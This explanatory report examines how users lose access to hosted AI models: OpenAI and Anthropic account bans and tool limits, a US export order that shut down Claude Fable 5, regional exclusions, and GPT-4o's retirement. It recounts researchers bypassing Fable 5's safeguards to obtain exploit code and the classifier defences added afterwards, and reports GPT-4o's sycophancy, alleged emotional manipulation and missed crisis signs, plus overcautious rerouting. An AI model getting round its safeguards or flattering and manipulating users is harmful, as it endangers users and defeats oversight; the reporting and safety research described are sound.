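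OpenAI was more permissive about outside tools. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its Codex and ChatGPT team, responded to complaints that Codex allowances were running out at different rates. Sottiaux said most of the affected users had used sub2api, a program that turns a subscription into API traffic. IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026) reports that OpenAI's fraud controls flag people who share such traffic widely, but that subscribers may sign in through outside clients, including OpenCode.

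OpenAI was stricter about the number of accounts, and around the start of November it limited how many paid personal accounts could sign in on one device. 新智元 reports that the limit covers the Go, Plus and Pro plans but exempts free, Business, Enterprise and education accounts. Signing out of one account doesn't make room for another, and a customer can pay for a new subscription and then find that it won't open. OpenAI's account-sharing policy still allows a person to use one account on several devices.

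OpenAI also limits the number of paid subscriptions per payment card. The limit may not be entirely new, since by April 2025 someone had asked about a similar restriction on OpenAI's forum, in *How many users can subscribe to ChatGPT using the same payment method?* Nobody outside the company knows the thresholds, according to *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026) by ctsd, a German IT consultancy. ctsd argues that OpenAI's real aim is to move customers to more expensive plans, and warns that small agencies often have several accounts on one company card. The nine-person translation agency from earlier could be among them. Nine Plus accounts would cost it $180 a month, and it couldn't know in advance whether they would exceed the limit.

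From 7 November, ChatGPT users began reporting that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts. *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), from the VPN review site vpnlab.io, collects several cases. One Pro subscriber belonged to OpenAI's access programme for security specialists and protected the account with a physical key. The subscriber suspected that connecting through VPN servers in different regions had triggered the ban, but had no evidence. OpenAI told another user that their account was linked to one it had already closed. The user denied this and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. A third user, who had paid for about four years, sent a detailed second appeal, which OpenAI rejected in about a minute.

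In EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026), a developer describes losing years of chats and saved memories as well as access to a model. The article labels the users' reports unverified.

OpenAI's support account replied on the forum that it could not discuss individual cases in public, and directed people to the usual appeals process. OpenAI's help pages list possible grounds for deactivation, including account sharing, bypassing access restrictions and failing an identity check, but these grounds apply at any time and don't explain this episode. On 8 November, 每日经济新闻's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not published an announcement or the total number of banned accounts, and 第一财经 gave no explanation the next day. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI carried out one large operation or users noticed many unrelated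 bans at once.

*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, is the most useful attempt to separate evidence from rumour. According to the article, the reports came mainly from people who had resold free API credit, shared accounts, converted Codex into an API, bought plans at low regional prices or used student verification. Some people who said they had done none of this also lost accounts. The article connects the bans to three documented changes: OpenAI's earlier action against distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers), the new device and card limits, and usage policies due on 20 November that require OpenAI's approval for intermediaries selling model access. All three fit the reports, but none proves what caused the bans.

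### Enforcement or a change of terms

Ordinary enforcement better explains the bans for resale. A reseller collects money for capacity that the provider sold to one person, and conceals the identities of the actual users, who can include attackers. Sottiaux had warned publicly about sub2api nearly three months before the November reports. The categories that 机器之心 lists also look much more like the targets of a crackdown on fraud than a random sample of subscribers. However, people who post about a ban may misdescribe their own conduct, and nobody has counted how many innocent subscribers were banned.

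Banning outside tools looks more like a commercial decision. Anthropic and Google forbade them, while OpenAI expressly allowed them, so a provider can evidently run a subscription business without a ban. Anthropic said in February that a customer could hold several Max accounts, a practice OpenAI now restricts. The companies are entitled to protect their prices with different restrictions, and discounts for using a company's own app are common in other industries. But users who had connected an outside tool while it worked had reason to see the new restrictions as a change in what they had bought, whatever was already in the terms.

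OpenAI's device limit is clearly a change of terms, since a second or third paid account that opened in October might not open in November. Its timing supports ctsd's commercial reading. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reports that from December ChatGPT and Codex draw on a single allowance measured in tokens, with quick chats still exempt. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of this allowance. According to Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, OpenAI also told Codex users in November that it had been undercounting some requests, so their allowances would run out sooner at the same price. But OpenAI had doubled the Pro allowances on 30 October and promised that most people would not hit their limits more often after it combined them, which is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to give subscribers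 less for their money.

Token-based allowances could remove much of a provider's financial reason to restrict outside tools, if every request, whether from Codex or OpenCode, reduces the same allowance by what it costs to serve. The provider would still have to stop resale, because resellers sell the part of the allowance that ordinary subscribers leave unused.

Providers can also block requests from an outside tool without closing the subscriber's account. When Anthropic blocks a request from OpenCode, the subscriber sees the error, keeps their conversations, and can continue the same day with an API key. Closing the account is reasonable for a reseller with fifty customers but excessive for someone who connected the wrong program, especially if an automated filter made the decision.

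Even the milder penalty can be expensive. The programmer who ran 440 agent tasks a month through an outside tool on a $200 plan would have to pay another $1,120 a month, move the work into Claude Code, or cut it to 67 tasks. Before depending on such an arrangement, it makes sense to check whether the project would still be worth doing at the API price.

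## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 under a US export order

A government can cut off access to a hosted model even for customers who have followed the provider's rules. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Less than five hours later, Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

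Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the time of the order comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded the cutoff in a blog post of the same title, using a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it stopped responding.

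| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm Eastern | Willison's script gets its first error |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Some web pages date Fable 5's return to 18 or 19 June, but Anthropic's posts contradict them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also reported on 18 June that the model's status was still unresolved.

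### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French student in Boston, a bank in Paris and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

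Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking internet addresses outside the United States, because that would have left the student in Boston online. It needed to know each user's legal status, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account typically shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location. Anthropic had begun asking some users for identity documents in April, but it accepts driving licences, which often don't show nationality. Even a perfect check would have taken more than six months if Fable 5 had 200 million users and Anthropic could verify a million a day.

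The API made the problem harder because when a company builds Fable 5 into its own software, Anthropic sees the company's requests but not necessarily the person behind each one. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a business might breach the order if a foreign contractor used an internal tool that passed requests to the model.

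The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a narrower restriction. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A short list of known organisations is much easier to check than the general public.

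### The Amazon report

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Press reports and Anthropic trace them to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)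 adds that officials were worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

The two sides disagree about the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, in a call at 1 pm, without giving details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online. In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before issuing the order, and Anthropic didn't do so.

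Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It later tested other models on the same task, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model from China, so anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it for this purpose whatever the Commerce Department did.

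Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the shutdown. Anthropic reports that the center's testers judged both the original safeguards and the new ones extraordinarily strong.

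The government's best argument concerns what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, whatever Amazon's researchers extracted. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, and a small hole in them might lead to a larger one that exposes those abilities. A hole in Haiku 4.5's safeguards would expose only that model's weaker abilities. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level at which the administration saw a national security threat.

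The dispute is therefore over how much a narrow bypass reveals about the chance of a broad one. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing by governments and outside groups. It also said someone would probably find one eventually. A government that accepts that prediction has a reason to act early, but the same reasoning would justify blocking every highly capable model, since no company knows how to make safeguards that can't be bypassed.

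Politics may have contributed too. In early March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it extended Mythos access to about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of links to China. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the former Trump adviser Dean Ball could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's marketing, arguing that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will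 eventually believe it.

### Was access to the model an export?

The Commerce Department had never applied export controls to an AI model in this way. A Fable 5 user receives answers to questions but never gets the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country.

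One argument for the department is that foreign laboratories can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities, so access may give away some of the technology. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the country don't cover compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can, with much effort, work out much of the original code from it.

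Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The case was still pending when the department lifted the controls a week later. Even a strong legal challenge would have done little for most customers, because a provider threatened with criminal penalties will usually obey an order before disputing it.

### What came back on 1 July

Fable 5 returned with an additional safety classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8 and the user is notified. Anthropic had not notified users when it applied the model's limits on AI research.

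The 99% applies to only one known technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through lack the detail an attacker needs. It also monitors for repeated attempts, which is one reason it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

Much of the inconvenience of this protection falls on programmers. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a bypass would reach harmless material before anything dangerous. It says Amazon's technique got only as far as this "safety margin". The new classifier flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who chose Fable 5, and perhaps paid extra for it, may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 when fixing a memory error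 in their own software.

Through 7 July, subscribers on the Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that date they needed usage credits. Anthropic restored its own apps and API first and promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as it could. A firm that had bought Claude through Amazon to protect itself from a mistaken ban was still exposed to the export order, and may have waited longer for Fable 5 to return.

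*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return for the lifting of the restrictions, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave neither Anthropic nor its customers a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

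OpenAI soon faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 in late June to only a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Delaying a model's release annoys people who want it but does less damage than withdrawing a model, because nobody has built anything that depends on an unreleased one.

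### Why the damage was limited

Fable 5 was three days old when it was shut down, and every other Claude model kept working. Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8. The nine-person translation agency described earlier needs 300 hours to move its work to a new model. Even if its whole staff had done nothing else from Tuesday morning to Friday evening, they would have put in only 288 hours, so the agency would still have had its old system and could have gone back to it on Monday.

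Companies that had specified Opus 4.8 in their requests had nothing to change, but those whose software automatically adopted the newest model were more exposed. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for hidden connections to Fable 5, including undated model names and automatic backups, and to check that the replacement met their promises to customers.

The same order would have been much more expensive if it had covered all Claude models, or if it had come after a year of use. Within one working week, idle staff would cost the agency more than moving to a competitor, so it should wait out a three-day shutdown but move if the shutdown will last three weeks. But nobody could have told the agency how long this one would last. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding on 12 June, and on 18 June an executive was "very confident" that the models would return within days, but they took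 another 13 days.

### Reactions in Europe

European politicians quickly called the order a "kill switch", among them Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected similar reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. That was true, but they had no settled systems built on it and could still use Opus 4.8.

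Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. The evidence supports this, since the order applied to every foreign nationality and Americans lost access too. But a hospital that relies on a model can still lose it completely, even if the American order is aimed at someone else.

The European Commission said that such measures must "not be discriminatory" and called for more technological independence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. It had already proposed its main plan on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plan consisted of laws to support European chips, cloud services and AI, and aimed to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission estimated the total investment at €422 billion over a decade but had not settled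 who would pay. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet its strict standard for European control.

More data centres in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 running there. The order depended on who was using the model, not where the servers were, so a French user would have lost access even if Anthropic had run the model in Marseille. European computers help only if they run a model that the US government can't withdraw, such as one from the French company Mistral or an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

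Europeans disagreed about what to do next. Some researchers quoted by The Decoder wanted a large joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic can't override an American export order, though a trade agreement between governments might make such an order less likely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, preferred smaller, more efficient models that need less electricity, and questioned whether a race to close a gap of a few percentage points was worthwhile.

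A hospital or company could not have used these proposals the following week. The same is true of the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), which treated the shutdown as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, and of the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), which demanded an immediate summit. Lawyers had more practical suggestions. Spencer Fane recommended contracts that require a supplier to warn its customers of threatened export orders, reduce fees during a shutdown and show that it can switch to another model. The firm observed that an 18-day loss is longer than the outages that contracts usually compensate with credits, but shorter than those that let a customer leave.

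### Anthropic's own limits on countries and owners

Anthropic also excludes people by country even when no order names its models. It doesn't offer Claude in Russia or China, and in September 2025 it extended the exclusion to companies controlled by owners in such places, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) sets the main test at more than 50% direct or indirect ownership. A Singapore software firm that is 60% Chinese-owned can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore. A 40% Chinese stake would be below that threshold, but the firm would still be excluded if the owner controlled it in some other way.

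Anthropic's reason for the ownership test is that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary can't easily refuse its parent. Anthropic also wants to stop such firms from using Claude's answers to train competing models, which protects its business as well as national security. The test at least lets a company work out in advance whether it qualifies, but a company that fails it loses access even if it has no ties to any military.

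In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off people who work for Russian companies abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the rule dated from the previous year. The outlets had apparently misread Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November. The list of supported countries was the same as in May.

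Suspensions had nevertheless become more visible. From 1 October, users in Russia reported losing their accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). They included Roman Maresov, who runs online retail at the Russian technology company Yandex, and someone who had paid $200 a month for over a year and connected through a server in Helsinki. A smaller wave had occurred in May, and people in Hong Kong, which Anthropic doesn't support either, reported similar losses. Many of these users were probably breaking the location rule by hiding where they were, and Anthropic's rules exclude Maresov because of his employer.

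The complaints later that month from Russians living abroad are harder to explain. One man in New Zealand, a supported country, wrote on Reddit that Anthropic had suspended his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. It had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. According to Meduza, people in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems in the comments. Another user, who complained on X, could still export his chats but did not regain access when he appealed.

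The timing suggests that the passports mattered, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic bans people for their nationality. Anthropic checks only some users, and may have chosen these because it already suspected them of something. Some Chinese passport holders passed the same check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that nationality alone was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules don't mention citizenship. Meduza reports that the suspensions affected Russians abroad who had no local residence permit. This would fit a system that assumes people live in the country that issued their passport unless they prove otherwise, but Anthropic has not confirmed any explanation.

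TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported worries about how Anthropic would store and use the data from its identity check. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that its contractor, Persona, holds the document images and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. Anthropic can view them when it reviews an appeal. It accepts driving licences as well as passports, so a Russian in Auckland could submit a New Zealand licence, which is better evidence of where they live than a passport. It is unknown whether that would have saved the account, because Anthropic has not told users how it decides where someone lives.

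## The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

A provider can also take a model away while leaving every account open. OpenAI did this twice with GPT-4o, in August 2025 and February 2026. Users protested both times, and many wrote as if they had lost a friend.

### From default model to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT. It stayed the default for 451 days, longer than any other model by Wu's count, which excludes the original ChatGPT model. Users found it relaxed and warm, and it often used emoji.

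In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The new version praised whatever users said and went along with plainly dangerous decisions, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a retrospective from the Chinese technology site 量子位. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The model's training used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

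OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. During the launch broadcast, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users' old conversations now opened in GPT-5, with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. GPT-5 also made a poor first impression because of an unrelated fault. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the system that switches between GPT-5's models had been broken for much of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

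Altman agreed within a day to restore GPT-4o. It came back that weekend for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, who had to turn on a setting to see it, and a few days later it was in the menu for all paying users, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Free users didn't get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it again.

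The next dispute was over rerouting, or answering a request with a different model from the one the user chose. On 2 September, OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would reroute some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. It said these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. By the end of the month, GPT-4o users had noticed that some replies sounded like another model.

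Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and that users could confirm a switch only by asking. A subscriber describing a bad day at work might get one reply from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users could not turn this off. Some neurodivergent users, who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, reported overcautious reactions to neutral statements, and The Decoder adds that these users lost track of conversations more often.

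On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is not much notice. But Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using the model inside their custom GPTs until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Everyone's existing conversations continued with newer models. GPT-4o also remained in the API, where OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining versions on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

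### OpenAI's reasons, and how many people 0.1% is

OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. The company said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Most use had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let OpenAI concentrate on the models most people use. That is a reasonable aim, since an old model still takes up servers and engineers have to test it whenever they change the app.

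Because ChatGPT has so many users, even 0.1% of them is a large number of people. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption may be low, because ChatGPT had more than 700 million users in August 2025, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you': Sam Altman restores GPT-4o for plus subscribers* (2025). If 300 million of them used ChatGPT on a typical day, 0.1% would be 300,000 people, and 0.1% of all 700 million would be 700,000.

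The 0.1% figure also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. Free users couldn't, and paying users had to switch to it from the default, as supporters pointed out in a petition that 量子位 describes. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. The daily count would also miss someone who used GPT-4o once a week on the other six days. These points don't show that GPT-4o was popular by early 2026, but OpenAI could have published its share among paying users and didn't.

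OpenAI didn't cite safety in its announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o, though many people assume that was the reason, and the company had grounds for concern. In August 2025 it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Families began suing OpenAI that month, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. But OpenAI kept selling the model through the API, so it evidently didn't think GPT-4o was too dangerous to run at all. It may have seen more risk in ChatGPT, where lonely and distressed people talked to the model directly, than in the API, where a developer might use it to sort invoices.

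### What the protesters wrote

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of the posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 6.3% expressed both.

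The practical complaints resemble those of any business that loses a supplier. One person in a creative business called the sudden removal a huge blow. Users who were attached to GPT-4o often thought of it as an individual. One had named theirs Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", so moving to a competitor would be pointless. Lai suggests that this is why few of the posts describe switching to another service.

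Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people talk about their rights. A program searched the posts for words about lost choice and for words about rights, consent and having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of the others. It appeared in 16 (51.6%) of the posts that used the strongest words for lost choice, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of these posts. Among the 41 posts that described a loss of choice in milder but explicit terms, 14.6% used rights language, no higher than among posts that didn't mention a loss of choice. Expressions of grief showed no clear link with loss of choice.

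That is thin evidence for a psychological mechanism. Some of the overlap may come from vocabulary, because a person who writes that OpenAI "forced" a model on them is already using language close to that of rights. The posts came from 381 accounts, so a few prolific users could shift the results. Lai acknowledges that people exaggerate for an audience and that the study shows associations rather than causes. The study also covers only one platform, one language and nine days.

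Users' attachment to the model may have varied a good deal by language. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours, mostly on X, and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the difference to culture, but the sample is small, and people who post about AI in Japanese may differ in other ways from those who post in English.

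Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined each category and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, to classify the posts. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 11% cited personalised help or a shared history of working together.

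Nearly half of the classifiable posts contained a demand. A post could contain up to three, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop rerouting and other interference with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Let users choose their model or refuse a switch | 20% |
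| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Preserve the model or allow independent use, for example by releasing its weights | 4% |
| Compensate users or offer other redress | 1% |

Users asked for explanations slightly more often than they asked for the model. OpenAI could have provided these explanations without keeping GPT-4o running. Its staff sometimes made matters worse. One employee, who posts as roon, wrote "I hope it dies soon" about GPT-4o and later deleted the post.

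The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, where one human coder agreed moderately to well with a panel of five AI models. The coding of demands hasn't had the same check. Like Lai's study, this one covers only people who joined a campaign. Even if GPT-4o had only 100,000 daily users at the end, the 6,270 accounts would equal about 6% of them. The other users may have depended on it just as much, or may have moved to GPT-5.2 without minding much.

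### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotional-support conversations, each with ten user messages. The researchers ran each conversation five times with every model, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

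The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. If the models were equally empathetic, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in nine. However, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and lower on avoiding advice that should come from a professional (9.28 against 9.70).

Some individual replies were alarming in ways the averages don't show. In a conversation with a 17-year-old in acute distress who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In another, a lonely retired person became dependent on the AI, and GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. GPT-4o did better with a person having panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for safe advice compared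 with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

Keeman and Keeman think users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies were less consistent. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o was much more erratic at spotting crises, but its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The scores for o4-mini varied even more, yet users held no vigil for it. The researchers reply that most people didn't chat with o4-mini and so never formed a bond with it, which is possible but untested.

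The test may also not have measured what users missed. The judge is a product of Michael Keeman's company, and the researchers haven't yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. Its definition of empathy is recognising and validating feelings. A model can do that well and still lack the playfulness, or the memory of last month's conversation, that made GPT-4o feel like company. The researchers also sent the models scripted messages through the API, whereas subscribers had used GPT-4o inside ChatGPT, possibly in a later version. Most of those who complained were comparing it with the full GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The study is better evidence that GPT-4o missed signs of danger than that its users imagined the difference in warmth.

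### Do users have a claim to a particular model?

The argument that OpenAI owed GPT-4o's users something when it withdrew the model starts with the company's own conduct. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a warm personality, and on launch day Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. The company also sold subscriptions that let people choose their model. On this view, OpenAI encouraged people to build their work or personal lives around GPT-4o and so had an obligation to them. The opposing argument is that a company may withdraw a product its customers love, just as a café may close even if its regulars are heartbroken. A monthly subscription buys a month of service, and a company that had to run every model forever would release fewer of them.

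Any obligation OpenAI has to a user depends on what that user stands to lose. Longer notice would mainly help people who used GPT-4o for work. The translation agency described earlier needs 300 hours to adapt its prompts to a new model. That would take one employee seven and a half weeks at 40 hours a week, so the 15 days' notice that ordinary subscribers got would cover little more than a quarter of the job. The 64 days OpenAI gave organisations for their custom GPTs would have been enough.

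Notice does less for people who are attached to the model. It gives them time to save conversations and say goodbye, which one person in Lai's study wished they had been able to do. Naito recommends keeping the old and new models both available for a short period so that attachment can shift. Paying users effectively had a six-month overlap, from August to February, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement. But OpenAI didn't publish an end date until the last two weeks of the overlap, so users had little reason to prepare before then.

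A legacy option would keep the old model available to those who want it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to 量子位. OpenAI could have charged extra for GPT-4o to find out whether its users would cover the cost. It was already running versions of the model for API customers, which weakens the argument about upkeep, although ChatGPT needs its own testing and safety systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people using the API to build their own versions of GPT-4o before the retirement, but these would last only as long as the API did.

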